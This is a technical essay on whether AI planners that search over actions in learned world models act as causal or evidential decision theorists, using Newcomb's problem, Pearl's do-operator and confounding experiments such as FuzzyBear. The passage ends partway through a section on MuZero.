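# Does Hand-Coded Search over Actions Make an AI System a Causal Decision Theorist?

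## What is search over actions, and what separates causal from evidential choice?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what its choice will lead to. In nearly every version, the agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and weights it by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action. It adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The versions differ in how they interpret "if the agent takes the action". In causal decision theory (CDT), the probabilities depend on what the action would cause. In evidential decision theory (EDT), they are the probabilities one should assign on learning that the agent took the action. The two theories give the same answer for most choices, since an action is usually evidence for the same things it causes. They can give different answers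 when something the agent cannot influence is correlated with its choice.

Philosophers have argued about causal and evidential choice for more than fifty years, mostly with human choosers in mind. Nobody can inspect the formula a person uses to choose, but with some AI agents one can read the choosing procedure, because a programmer wrote it by hand. The procedure, called search over actions, tries each available action in a model of the world and takes the one with the best predicted result. Reading this code may not be enough to identify the agent's decision theory, because the world model is not hand-written.

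### An agent in two parts

That half is the learned model, a predictor that engineers fit to data. It takes in a history (everything the agent has observed and done so far) together with an action, and it returns probabilities for what happens next. The hand-written half is the planner, which proposes candidate actions, meaning actions that it inserts into the model to see what would follow before the agent does anything. Stripped down, the planner is a loop:

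```
def choose(h):                          # h = history so far
    for a in candidate_actions:
        prediction = model(h, a)        # a probability for each outcome y
        value[a] = sum(prediction[y] * U(y) for y in outcomes)
    return the a with the highest value[a]
```

Working systems use this same structure with a more sophisticated search. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a software platform for research on such agents, puts the model and the planner in separate modules. The planner needs only a function from the model that scores a candidate sequence of actions, so a researcher can replace either module without changing the other. The simplest planner on the platform draws a batch of sequences, scores them and keeps the best. A more common one, the Cross-Entropy Method, repeats the search over several rounds. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*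 (2026) describes it, the planner samples sequences, keeps the highest-scoring ones, fits a bell curve to them, and samples again from that curve. The agent then carries out only the beginning of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. Engineers call this routine model-predictive control.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), by the same two lead authors, describes a network of 15 million parameters, small by current standards, trained to control simulated bodies from images. One component compresses an image into a short vector, and another predicts the next vector from that vector and an action. The training data are images and actions recorded under behaviour policies, the rules that chose the actions during recording. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted vector and the actual next vector, while a further term keeps the vectors from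 all becoming the same. The parameters are fixed after training. In each round, the planner tries 300 candidate action sequences and ranks highest those whose predicted final vector is closest to the vector of a goal image.

The predictor is trained on actions that a behaviour policy chose in response to particular situations, but during planning the search loop supplies the action through the same input.

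Some agents with a learned model do not search over actions when they act. The textbook contrasts planners with Dreamer-style agents, which train a policy on trajectories simulated by the model and then use the policy to produce actions directly. These agents therefore have no search loop whose decision theory one could ask about.

When a simulated arm pushes a block across a table, the choice between CDT and EDT hardly matters, because nobody has predicted the arm's next move and rearranged the table based on that prediction. To separate the theories, we need a problem in which someone has predicted the agent's action and set up the situation accordingly.

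### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that the agent knows all this.

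| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential agent ranks actions by expected utility conditional on the action, with y for the outcome and utility in dollars:

```
EDT:  E[U | a] = Σ_y P(y | a) · U(y)

one box:     0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0      = 900,000
both boxes:  0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000  = 101,000
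```

It takes one box, which has a much higher expected payoff than taking both. The probability that the box is full is 0.9 conditional on taking one box and 0.1 conditional on taking both, because each action is strong evidence about what the predictor did.

A causal agent refuses to let that probability change. The money went in, or did not, before the agent began to choose, and nothing it does now can move it. So whatever probability p it gives to a full box, it uses the same p for both actions:

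```
CDT:  E[U | do(a)] = Σ_y P(y | do(a)) · U(y)

one box:     p × 1,000,000
both boxes:  p × 1,000,000 + 1,000
```

It takes both. The value of p makes no difference, and neither does the accuracy of the predictor.

The predictor's accuracy does matter to the evidential agent. With these payoffs the two actions tie at an accuracy of 50.05%, so a predictor slightly better than a coin flip is enough. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, take this as a reason to think that such problems are fairly common. Their examples are employers predicting whether a recruit is trustworthy, parents predicting what their children intend, and somebody predicting an AI system, who may be able to read its source code.

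Which choice is right remains in dispute. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave rich. Defenders of CDT answer that those people got rich because the opaque box was already full, not because they left the $1,000 behind. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, adds the case of a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend would advise taking both, so the agent already knows what someone with all the facts would recommend. Other theories also compete, including functional decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if it set the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. We can ask which rule a given program follows without settling this dispute, because the answer depends on what the program computes, whether or not the rule is correct.

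### Confounders and the do-operator

The correlation between the agent's choice and the contents of the box is usually explained by a common cause. The choice cannot have caused the prediction, which came first, and the prediction does not cause the choice, since the agent never sees it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the common cause as an extra variable, the agent's predisposition to take one box or two, which influences both the prediction and the choice. Such a variable is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the action and the outcome and so correlates them even where neither causes the other.

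Confounders are far more common than million-dollar predictors, and EDT's advice does not always seem right when they are present. Schwarz's textbook uses a story tobacco companies once spread, in which smoking does not cause cancer but a gene causes both cancer and the wish to smoke. Suppose smoking is worth 1 unit and cancer −10, and someone who believes the story puts the chance of cancer at 80% given that they smoke and 20% given that they do not. Smoking then has an evidential value of −7 and abstaining −2, so the evidential agent abstains. But in the story abstaining does not prevent cancer, and smokers are 1 unit better off whether or not they have the gene. A reader who was sure about taking one box may be less sure about abstaining here, although the arithmetic has the same form.

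The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the causal side of this contrast a precise notation. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects, and the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability conditional on its direct causes. Everitt and colleagues use a graph with three variables: a hidden state s (the predisposition together with the contents of the box, or the gene), an action a, and an outcome y that depends on both.

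```
P(s, a, y)       =  P(s) · P(a | s) · P(y | s, a)

P(s, y | do(a))  =  P(s)            · P(y | s, a)
```

The second line applies the do-operator. Setting the action from outside deletes the factor P(a | s), which describes what normally produces the action, and leaves every other factor unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows that point into a. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) compares the result to a randomised experiment, in which a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, so nothing about the patients affects who gets it. The same rule holds for a graph of any size: the result is the product of all the factors except the one for the variable being set. The rule requires a graph because a table of correlations alone does not determine what do(a) would give.

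Conditioning, by contrast, keeps P(a | s) and uses it to infer the hidden state from the action. By Bayes' rule, P(s | a) = P(s) · P(a | s) / P(a), so hidden states that make the action more likely become more probable once the action is known.

The two operations can give very different predictions, as in an extreme case that *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) uses for a machine-checked proof. A hidden switch U is on with probability p, and two lamps, X and Y, copy it. Someone who sees X lit can be certain that Y is lit too, so the observational prediction is P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1. Someone who lights X by hand learns nothing about the switch, so the interventional prediction is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = p.

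### One difference, in the weights

A planner does not start from nothing. It has a history h, and from h the agent can work out a belief state, its probabilities over hidden facts before it tries any candidate action. Everitt and colleagues carry both theories over to this setting and split each prediction by hidden state. For a single decision the result is a pair of sums:

```
CDT:  E[U | h, do(a)]  =  Σ_s  P(s | h)     ·  Σ_y P(y | s, h, a) · U(y)

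EDT:  E[U | h, a]      =  Σ_s  P(s | h, a)  ·  Σ_y P(y | s, h, a) · U(y)
```

The right-hand parts are identical, so the causal and the evidential agent agree about what an action leads to, given the hidden state s. They also agree that past actions, which are part of h, are evidence about s. They differ only on whether the candidate action may also change the weights on the hidden states.

Newcomb's problem is a special case. In the version that Everitt and colleagues formalise, the box is full or empty with probability 0.5 each. If the predictor's error rate is 10%, an agent facing a full box takes one box with probability 0.9, and an agent facing an empty box does so with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives P(full | one box) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so the evidential sum for one box is $900,000, as before. The causal sum keeps the probability of a full box at 0.5, which gives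 $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two.

The two theories agree when the history already settles the hidden state, because the candidate action then adds no evidence about that state and P(s | h, a) equals P(s | h). MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a Newcomb problem in which both boxes are transparent. The evidential agent can see whether the million is there, so it takes both boxes, as the causal agent does. The "tickle defence", a well-known defence of EDT, is an attempt to extend this result to the original problem. It holds that an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires already knows the common cause of its choice and the prediction, so the choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that some agents lack this self-knowledge, and that a predictor may know more about how an agent decides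 than the agent does.

The philosophers of science Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, whose view Schwarz discusses, suggest that causal and evidential theorists do not really disagree about rational choice. Both could use the conditional formula, and they disagree only about whether an act counts as an intervention. For a planner, the question becomes whether the code intervenes when it inserts a candidate action into the model. This looks like setting a variable by hand, but the hidden state s appears nowhere in the code. Everitt and colleagues point out that one can merge several hidden states in a model into one without changing any prediction of the form P(y | h, a). The merger does not affect the evidential agent's choices, but a causal agent that uses the merged model starts to choose as the evidential agent does. The planner's call to `model(h, a)` returns one set of probabilities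 over outcomes, with any hidden states already summed out, so it does not show whether those states were weighted by P(s | h) or P(s | h, a).

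## Why does inserting candidate actions look like an intervention?

Even without looking inside the model, there is a reason to expect the planner to weight hidden states by P(s | h). The planner takes its candidate actions from a list, without working out which action the agent is disposed to take, so the usual causes of the agent's choices don't affect the value it inserts. Setting a variable regardless of its usual causes is very close to what Pearl means by an intervention.

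*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 1994) treats each variable in a causal graph as the output of a mechanism, a function of the variable's direct causes and a random disturbance. An intervention replaces one mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) does this in the smoking story by deleting the equation that determines whether a person smokes and putting "smokes" in place of that variable in the other equations.

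A planner appears to make the same deletion:

```
# how the action normally arises      # what the planner computes
s = hidden_state()                    s = hidden_state()
a = disposition(s)                    a = candidate
y = outcome(s, a)                     y = outcome(s, a)
```

### The argument in three steps

The LessWrong post *Decision theory* comes close to stating this argument. It describes an agent whose causal graph includes a node for its own action. The agent searches over the possible values of that node, and for each one it cuts the node off from its causes, leaves the probabilities of the other nodes unchanged, and computes the outcomes. The post concludes that such an agent "is simply a causal decision theorist", provided its author has understood causal decision theory correctly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) makes a related claim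 about existing software, that many narrow AI systems use causal decision theory implicitly, in the form of decision networks, which are graphs with a node marked as the decision.

Both works have explicit causal graphs in mind. For planners in general, one can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. For each candidate, the loop overwrites the action variable. It never runs the process that would normally produce the action.
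2. The agent computes its belief state from the history before the loop starts, and the loop uses the same belief state for every candidate.
3. So no candidate counts as evidence about hidden facts. The loop weights those facts by P(s | h) for every candidate, which makes its total CDT's sum.

The argument is easiest to check on a planner that stores its beliefs in one place and its knowledge of what actions do in another. Let b(s) be the belief state, and let T(s, a) be a transition function, which gives the probability of each outcome y when the agent takes action a in hidden state s. The planner then computes

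```
value(a) = Σ_s  b(s)  ·  Σ_y T(y | s, a) · U(y),      with b(s) = P(s | h)
```

This is the causal sum, term by term. It also fits the formula for CDT that the philosopher James Joyce (2009) gave in a talk on the probabilities of acts, which weights the value of an act by the probability of each "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. In the planner, the hidden state s serves as the dependency hypothesis, because once s is fixed, T gives the result of every action.

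T must also describe what an action brings about, not just what tends to accompany it. A programmer who writes the rules of a game into T meets this condition directly. Otherwise, we can use a result that Pearl derives from his definition of an intervention. Once we know all the direct causes of a variable, our other predictions are the same whether somebody set the variable or it took its value in the normal way. So if s and h together include everything that directly influences the agent's choice, P(y | s, h, a) is also the probability of y when the action is set from outside. If they leave out a confounder, T itself can contain a correlation that fixing the belief state will not remove.

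### Newcomb's problem with an explicit belief state

Suppose that the planner faces Newcomb's problem, and that its history gives no hint about the opaque box. Its belief state assigns probability 0.5 to a full box. The transition function only has to add up the money:

```
b = {full: 0.5, empty: 0.5}                    # fixed before the loop

one box:     0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0      =  500,000
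both boxes:  0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000  =  501,000
```

These values match the causal agent's from earlier, so the planner takes both boxes. The predictor's 90% accuracy is captured in the factor P(a | s), which the loop doesn't use.

One extra line in the loop reverses the result:

```
for a in candidate_actions:
    b_a = update(b, a)          # treat a as something the agent has observed
    value[a] = Σ_s b_a(s) · Σ_y T(y | s, a) · U(y)
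```

If `update` uses the predictor's accuracy, it returns a 0.9 probability that the box is full when the candidate action is taking one box, and 0.1 when the candidate is taking both. The expected values are then $900,000 and $101,000, the same as the evidential agent's. The program still searches over actions and inserts every candidate by hand.

So a loop over actions is not enough to make an agent causal. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes EDT itself as a loop over actions that one could program into a machine. Soares and Fallenstein also warn that, although iterating over the actions is simple, the programmer still has to decide what "would happen" if the agent took an action that it will not take. In the planner with an explicit belief state, the programmer made that decision by leaving `b` unchanged inside the loop.

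The argument also depends on which variable the loop sets. *Decision theory* considers two other agents that search and cut a node off from its causes in the same way. One searches over possible states of its own internal circuitry, and the other searches over possible outputs of the computation it runs, much as functional decision theory recommends. In both graphs, the predictor's forecast is an effect of the node the agent sets, so both agents take one box. This complication does not arise for a planner whose candidates are chess moves or motor commands, because the variable it sets is the physical action.

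### Where the conclusion holds

The clearest case is an agent with a simulator that its programmers wrote and know to be correct. In *Causal decision theories*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains CDT with a procedure that could almost be a specification for such an agent. The procedure takes the universe as it will be at the moment of acting, changes only the physical act, and runs the laws of physics forward. A chess program does this on a small scale. For each candidate move, it copies the current position, makes the move in the copy, and plays on from there.

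A program for a card game can do the same, although it cannot see its opponents' hands. It samples possible deals from its beliefs, b(s), and then tries each candidate card on all of them. The planner is causal because it draws the deals before it considers any card. If it drew new deals for each candidate, favouring those in which it would be likely to play that card, it would be computing the evidential sum.

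When the agent can observe the whole state, as in chess, the causal and evidential sums are equal, as they are with transparent boxes. The conclusion is then true but uninformative, because we could just as well call the chess program an evidential decision theorist. The argument is stronger for a planner with an explicit belief state about hidden facts, because the two sums can differ and the code determines which one the planner computes.

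The planner's beliefs need not be accurate for this. Sjölander defines both theories relative to the agent's own model of the world, so a CDT agent maximises the causal expectation according to that model.

Researchers in AI planning have defended a similar principle without mentioning decision theory. In an online colloquium on actions and change run by the journal ETAI, one contributor borrowed a rule from control theory, that "actions cannot affect the past". He inferred that an exogenous action, one that comes from outside the system being modelled, should never change anyone's beliefs about the past. But he limited the principle to cases where past beliefs do not allow one to predict the action. Newcomb's problem does not meet this condition, because the predictor uses facts about the past to predict the action and decides on that basis whether to put money in the box.

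### Agents outside their environment

Most AI research takes that condition for granted. Everitt and colleagues call the usual picture dualistic: the agent is separate from its environment, influences it only through its actions, and leaves no other information about itself there. This is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. For such agents they state a simpler rule, which they call Savage decision theory after the statistician Leonard Savage:

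```
SDT:  choose the action a with the highest  Σ_y P_a(y) · U(y)
```

Here P_a is the probability distribution over outcomes for action a. The planner's call to `model(h, a)` returns such a distribution. Pearl criticizes this notation, observing that action symbols in decision theory often serve only as indices, which distinguish one probability distribution from another without specifying what the action does.

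Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar rule from assumptions about rational preference. Their agent considers contracts, which are lists of payoffs, one for each thing it might observe. A rational agent accepts or rejects every contract, accepts the sum of any two contracts it would accept separately, and rejects a guaranteed loss. From conditions like these, they prove that the agent's choices fit some assignment of probabilities to the observations. To let actions affect what the agent observes, they define a choice between two actions as a choice between two separate environments, each with its own contract. They show that the agent then behaves as if it had one set of probabilities, p, for the first action and another, q, for the second.

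The axioms do not connect p with q, so they allow both one-boxing and two-boxing. An agent can give a full box probability 0.5 in both environments and take both boxes, or give it 0.9 in the one-box environment and 0.1 in the two-box environment and take one box. The by-construction argument therefore can't rest on separate environments alone, even though an action that comes with its own environment is not an event inside any of them and cannot be evidence about what they contain.

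Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Savage's rule, which does not determine whether P_a is P(y | do(a)) or P(y | a). They therefore hold that Newcomb's problem cannot be properly formulated in Savage's terms without that information. The omission is harmless in a truly dualistic environment, and Pearl's treatment of interventions shows why. He represents an intervention as an extra variable that has no causes within the graph and points into the action. Ordinary conditioning on that variable gives the same answer as the do-operator. An agent that really stands outside its environment is like this variable, so its choice carries information only about its effects.

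So dualism does support the by-construction argument, but that support depends on the agent's situation rather than its code. The same program can go from a dualistic environment to a Newcomb-like one if somebody reads its source code and bets on its next move.

### Acts and actions

Pearl has a more general reason for treating one's own options as interventions. In his book *Causality* he distinguishes acts from actions. An act is behaviour seen from outside, as a product of the agent's beliefs, dispositions and surroundings. Other people can predict it and treat it as evidence about what produced it. An action is an option as the agent sees it while deliberating. Pearl holds that an action provides no evidence because it has not happened yet, and that it becomes an act only when the agent carries it out.

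A planner has counterparts to both actions and acts in Pearl's sense. A candidate is an action while the planner is searching. Once the agent carries it out, it is an act that joins the history h, and the next belief state can take it into account. In the Newcomb example, an agent that knows how accurate the predictor is assigns probability 0.5 to the opaque box being full throughout the search. After taking both boxes, it should lower that probability to 0.1 before it opens the opaque one.

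Defenders of CDT accept this, though it may seem inconsistent. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) cites Pearl's distinction in explaining that causal and evidential decision theorists both think ordinary conditional probability is the right way to update beliefs after acting. Someone who has just asked for both boxes should expect to get $1,000, whichever theory they hold. Causal decision theorists only deny that this expectation should have guided the choice.

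Pearl's distinction describes how he thinks an agent should treat its options, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular program treats them that way. The planner with the extra `update` line does not. Oesterheld treats the question of which AI architectures match which decision theories as a research question in its own right, and leaves open which theory, if any, describes current reinforcement learning algorithms.

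### Can an agent predict its own choice?

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue for a stronger thesis, often summarised as "deliberation crowds out prediction": an agent cannot assign probabilities to the options it is deliberating about. If they are right, a deliberating agent cannot use Bayes' rule to get P(s | h, a), because that requires P(a | h), the probability that it will choose a. The agent would be left with P(s | h), as CDT recommends. The planner's code appears to fit the thesis, since it has no variable for the probability of a candidate.

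Part of Spohn and Levi's case concerns betting. We often measure someone's probability for an event by finding the odds at which they would bet on it. But if you offer me a bet that I will take one box, I can win it by taking one box. Whether I accept depends on how the prize compares with what I would give up by changing my choice, so the odds do not show how likely I thought the choice was beforehand. Spohn and Levi also argue that such probabilities would be useless, since an agent can compare the values of its options without knowing how likely it is to pick each one.

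Formal work on EDT runs into a related difficulty. Everitt and colleagues must require that the agent's model give every action a probability above zero, because the agent could not otherwise condition on it. Yet they also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, so an agent that knew its own policy would give all but one of its actions probability zero. Adding a little randomness does not fully solve this. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will almost certainly take a bad action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. If it takes the best action, it has been damaged and would pay to have itself reset, so an evidential calculation may rank the best action below a worse one. A planner that keeps its belief state fixed avoids the problem, because it does not infer what would have caused it to take the action.

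Other philosophers reject the thesis. Włodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in a 2002 paper and concluded that deliberation need not crowd out self-prediction. Alan Hájek went further in his 2016 paper *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, arguing that it can be rational to assign probabilities to one's options while choosing among them. The betting argument seems to show only that bets measure these probabilities poorly, and the agent could still have them.

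Joyce, who defends CDT, replies to Levi that agents can have beliefs about what they will do, and that a causal agent sometimes needs them. In his 2009 talk, Joyce says that causal agents treat information about their acts as irrelevant to the decision, except where it indicates what those acts are likely to cause. The exception matters in Death in Damascus. A man must spend the next day in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in the city he was predicted to choose. The prediction is right 90% of the time, whichever city he picks. Suppose he believes with probability 0.6 that Death is in Damascus. A planner with this belief state gives him a 60% chance of surviving in Aleppo and a 40% chance in Damascus, so it chooses Aleppo. But once he knows that he is going to Aleppo, he should think that Death is probably there too. If he runs the search again with that belief, it chooses Damascus,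 and if he updates his belief and runs it once more, it chooses Aleppo.

Joyce's *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* answers a family of objections to CDT by saying that agents should not commit to an act until they have processed all the available information about what their acts would cause. An agent that follows this advice would revise its belief state as it became more confident about its own choice. The planner follows a simpler form of CDT, since it computes its belief state once and searches once. In Newcomb's problem, this difference does not change the choice. If the planner notices that it is about to take both boxes, lowers the probability of a full box to 0.1 and searches again, taking one box is worth $100,000 and taking both is worth $101,000, so it still takes both.

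This dispute matters little to the by-construction argument, because a programmer can leave act probabilities out of a planner whether or not rational agents can have them. Leaving them out also doesn't guarantee a causal agent. A network trained to predict outcomes from histories and actions learns to output the conditional probability P(y | h, a) directly, and can do so without computing P(a | h). A planner that calls this network therefore uses conditional probabilities but has no variable for the probability of a candidate action.

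In such an agent, the belief state may not exist as a separate object. *WorldPlanner* (2025) combines a hand-written tree search with a learned visual world model, a diffusion network that takes actions as input. The model has no hand-written table b(s) of hidden facts, and no hand-written function T(s, a) that holds those facts fixed while the action varies. The network receives the candidate action together with the observations, and anything it infers about hidden facts may depend on both. The by-construction argument depends on the agent representing hidden facts separately from the action, which a learned model doesn't guarantee.

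## Can a learned model bring correlations back into the search?

One objection to the by-construction argument is that when a planner calls `model(h, a)`, it only sets an input to a computer program. Pearl's do-operator represents setting a variable in the world, and the call does not guarantee that the program's output describes what would happen if that variable were set.

Suppose a table lists how often it rained after each barometer reading. Anyone can look up the row for a low reading at any time and for any reason, but the row still gives the frequency of rain on days when the air pressure lowered the reading, not on days when somebody pushed the needle down by hand.

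Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same result for neural networks that predict the outcome of a sequence of actions. With q for the network's prediction and P for the real probabilities, the derivation comes down to three lines:

```
q(y | h, do(a))  =  q(y | h, a)         # inside the network, a is only an input
q(y | h, a)      =  P(y | h, a)         # if training is perfect
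P(y | h, a)      ≠  P(y | h, do(a))     # in general, in the world
```

The first line holds because no part of the network computes the action from hidden facts. The do-operator therefore has no arrow to remove, so intervening on the input is the same as conditioning on it.

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, make a similar distinction between two ways of training a model. An earlier method hides an object from the network and has it infer the object from the others. This changes the network's input, but the outcomes it learns to predict still come from the same recording. Resani and Shi instead save the full state of a simulator and run it forward twice, once with the action and once with a reference action, so the outcomes change too. A planner that overwrites an input is like the earlier method, because its candidate action doesn't affect the world that produced the training data.

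### What training puts into the model

Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on recorded outcomes. Among all the records with history h and action a, the single prediction with the lowest squared error is the average outcome. A network that outputs probabilities does best by matching the frequencies. Either way, the result depends on which hidden states occurred in those records, and the behaviour policy influenced that by choosing a more often in some states than in others. With π(a | s, h) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in hidden state s, the network converges to

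```
P(y | h, a)  =  Σ_s  P(s | h, a)  ·  P(y | s, h, a)

where  P(s | h, a)  =  P(s | h) · π(a | s, h)  /  Σ_s' P(s' | h) · π(a | s', h)
```

The learned model's probabilities have the form of EDT's weights. The planner has no code that updates beliefs on the candidate action, and needs none, because the averaging happened during training.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) also writes an ordinary world model's prediction as an average over the confounder, weighted by the confounder's probability given the state and the action. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), on planning with generated video, deals with the gap by assuming conditions under which the conditional prediction equals the interventional one. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) states that this equality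 holds only with enough variation in the recorded actions and a valid causal argument.

### A bear in the forest

Rezende and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, illustrate the problem with a small decision problem called FuzzyBear. An agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 0.5. It can hug the bear or run away. Hugging a teddy is worth 1, hugging a grizzly is worth −0.5, and running away is worth 0. An agent that decides to hug before it knows which bear it will meet can therefore expect

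```
0.5 × 1  +  0.5 × (−0.5)  =  0.25
```

In a second version, AvoidFuzzyBear, the agent can also stay at home for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. It should stay at home, because even an agent that looks at the bear first, then hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies, averages only 0.5 in the forest.

The agent plans with a model that predicts the reward from the starting point and two actions, "visit the forest" and "hug". The model's inputs don't include which kind of bear is in the forest. The behaviour policy that produced the training data did see the bear, and it mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. A visit followed by a hug therefore usually ended well in the data, so the model predicts a reward close to 1 for those actions.

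To put numbers on this, take a behaviour policy that hugs 90% of the teddies it meets and 10% of the grizzlies:

```
P(teddy | hug)     =  0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1)  =  0.9
predicted reward   =  0.9 × 1  +  0.1 × (−0.5)             =  0.85
```

The planner compares 0.85 with 0.6 and leaves home. If it then carries out its plan and hugs whatever it meets, it gets 0.25 on average.

The prediction of 0.85 is accurate for hugs by the old agent, which the data describes. Someone who hears that the old agent went into the forest and hugged a bear should expect a reward of 0.85, because the hug is evidence that the bear was a teddy. But the planner uses the number to predict what it would get by hugging a bear itself, which is a different question.

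The size of the error depends on the behaviour policy, although the forest and the bears stay the same:

| Teddies hugged | Grizzlies hugged | Predicted reward for hugging | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | Forest |
| 90% | 10% | 0.85 | Forest |
| 75% | 25% | 0.625 | Forest |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | Home |
| 10% | 90% | −0.35 | Home |

Only the policy that ignores the bear gives the correct value of 0.25. With symmetrical policies like these, the planner leaves home if the old agent hugged more than about 73% of the teddies. A more skilful behaviour policy therefore makes the planner's mistake worse.

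More data of the same kind won't correct this. Song and Cai (2026) prove in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that when somebody sets the action from outside, even the best possible observational predictor has an expected squared error of at least the squared gap between its prediction and the correct interventional one. In the 90% example the gap is 0.60, so the predictor's expected squared error is 0.36 higher than the minimum possible without knowing which bear is coming.

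A model that predicts the recorded data accurately may still have this problem. In a synthetic test by Resani and Shi, a hidden context made irrelevant variables move together with the action during training. Of the networks they compared, the one with the lowest prediction error had no representation of where the action takes effect. They also built a network that had to pick one variable for the action to act on, and it picked an irrelevant one in every test case.

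Rezende and colleagues trace the problem to confounders, meaning any information that the policy used to choose actions but that the model doesn't receive. They call a model that omits some of the observations a partial model. A model that generates every observation in turn would first predict a bear and then predict the result of hugging that bear, which gives the right answer in FuzzyBear. But generating images at every step is slow, so engineers often prefer partial models. MuZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by searching in a model it had learned, uses a partial model.

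Outside games, Rezende and colleagues mention a medical model that could mistakenly learn that leaving the hospital makes people more likely to be healthy, because doctors usually discharge patients who have recovered. A planner that relied on this model would rate sending sick patients home as beneficial.

### What happened in the experiments

Rezende and colleagues compared ordinary partial models with a corrected version that uses a method called backdoor adjustment. For this, the corrected version also receives a variable recorded from inside the policy. In most of the tests, this variable was the action the policy had selected, which random exploration sometimes replaced with another.

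Their first test involved no neural networks. They generated 500 random policies for FuzzyBear, calculated the model that unlimited data from each policy would produce, and found the highest value a planner could reach inside each model. Since the models were exact, imperfect training can't explain the results. As the behaviour policy improved, the ordinary model's value rose above what an agent could achieve in the real environment, and when the policy was bad, the value was too low. The corrected model's value never exceeded what an agent could achieve. On AvoidFuzzyBear, it was 0.6 for every policy, because the best plan under the corrected model was always to stay at home. The ordinary model's values varied with the policy and were often too high, with going to the forest as the best plan.

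They also varied the amount of random exploration, starting from a policy that always treats each bear correctly. Without exploration, the ordinary model gives FuzzyBear a value of 1.0, twice what any agent can get. The value falls as exploration increases, reaching 0.25 when all actions are random. If ε is the share of actions chosen at random, the formula above gives a predicted reward of 1 − 0.75ε for hugging. A planner on AvoidFuzzyBear would therefore leave home unless more than 53% of the recorded actions were random, so a small amount of exploration does little to prevent this mistake.

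The next tests used trained networks and real search. On AvoidFuzzyBear, the search method was expectimax, which takes the best value wherever the agent chooses and the average wherever chance decides. The search covered the choice to leave home, the chance event in the forest, and the choice to hug or run. The agent failed only with the ordinary model, consistently choosing the forest, and only when the search was deep enough to include the second choice. A shallower search relied on the predicted value of entering the forest, which is correct because the agent makes that choice before any bear appears.

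MiniPacman, a simplified Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts, was a harder test. The researchers trained all the models on data from one pretrained policy, so that differences in exploration could not affect the comparison. Both expectimax and the kind of tree search that MuZero uses earned visibly less reward with the ordinary model than with the corrected one. With the corrected model, the tree search found a much better policy than the one that supplied the data.

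The last environment was a three-dimensional, T-shaped maze with food placed at random on the left or the right. A trained agent turns towards the food, so in its data a turn is evidence about where the food is. The researchers gave each model the first three frames, before the food was visible, and had it generate the rest of the episode for a given series of actions. The ordinary model generated food too often, while the corrected model generated it about half the time, which is the correct rate. Later in training, however, the agent's behaviour became more predictable and the corrected model also began to generate food too often. The researchers say continued exploration would prevent this.

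Another experiment used the 90% behaviour policy from the example above, which visited the forest half the time and, once there, acted optimally with probability 0.9. Instead of searching, the researchers trained a new policy entirely on simulated experience from each model. Across 50 runs, the policy trained in the ordinary model had a predicted reward above 0.6 but an actual reward below it. For the policy trained in the corrected model, both were 0.6. The error appeared even without a search loop, which suggests that it comes from the model.

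### Why MuZero suffers less

MuZero's tree search did better than this analysis suggests it would. It builds a tree of possible action sequences and spends most of its simulations on branches that look promising. Rezende and colleagues say it performed "surprisingly well" in environments with chance events, even with an uncorrected model. They inspected the search trees on AvoidFuzzyBear and found several reasons for this.

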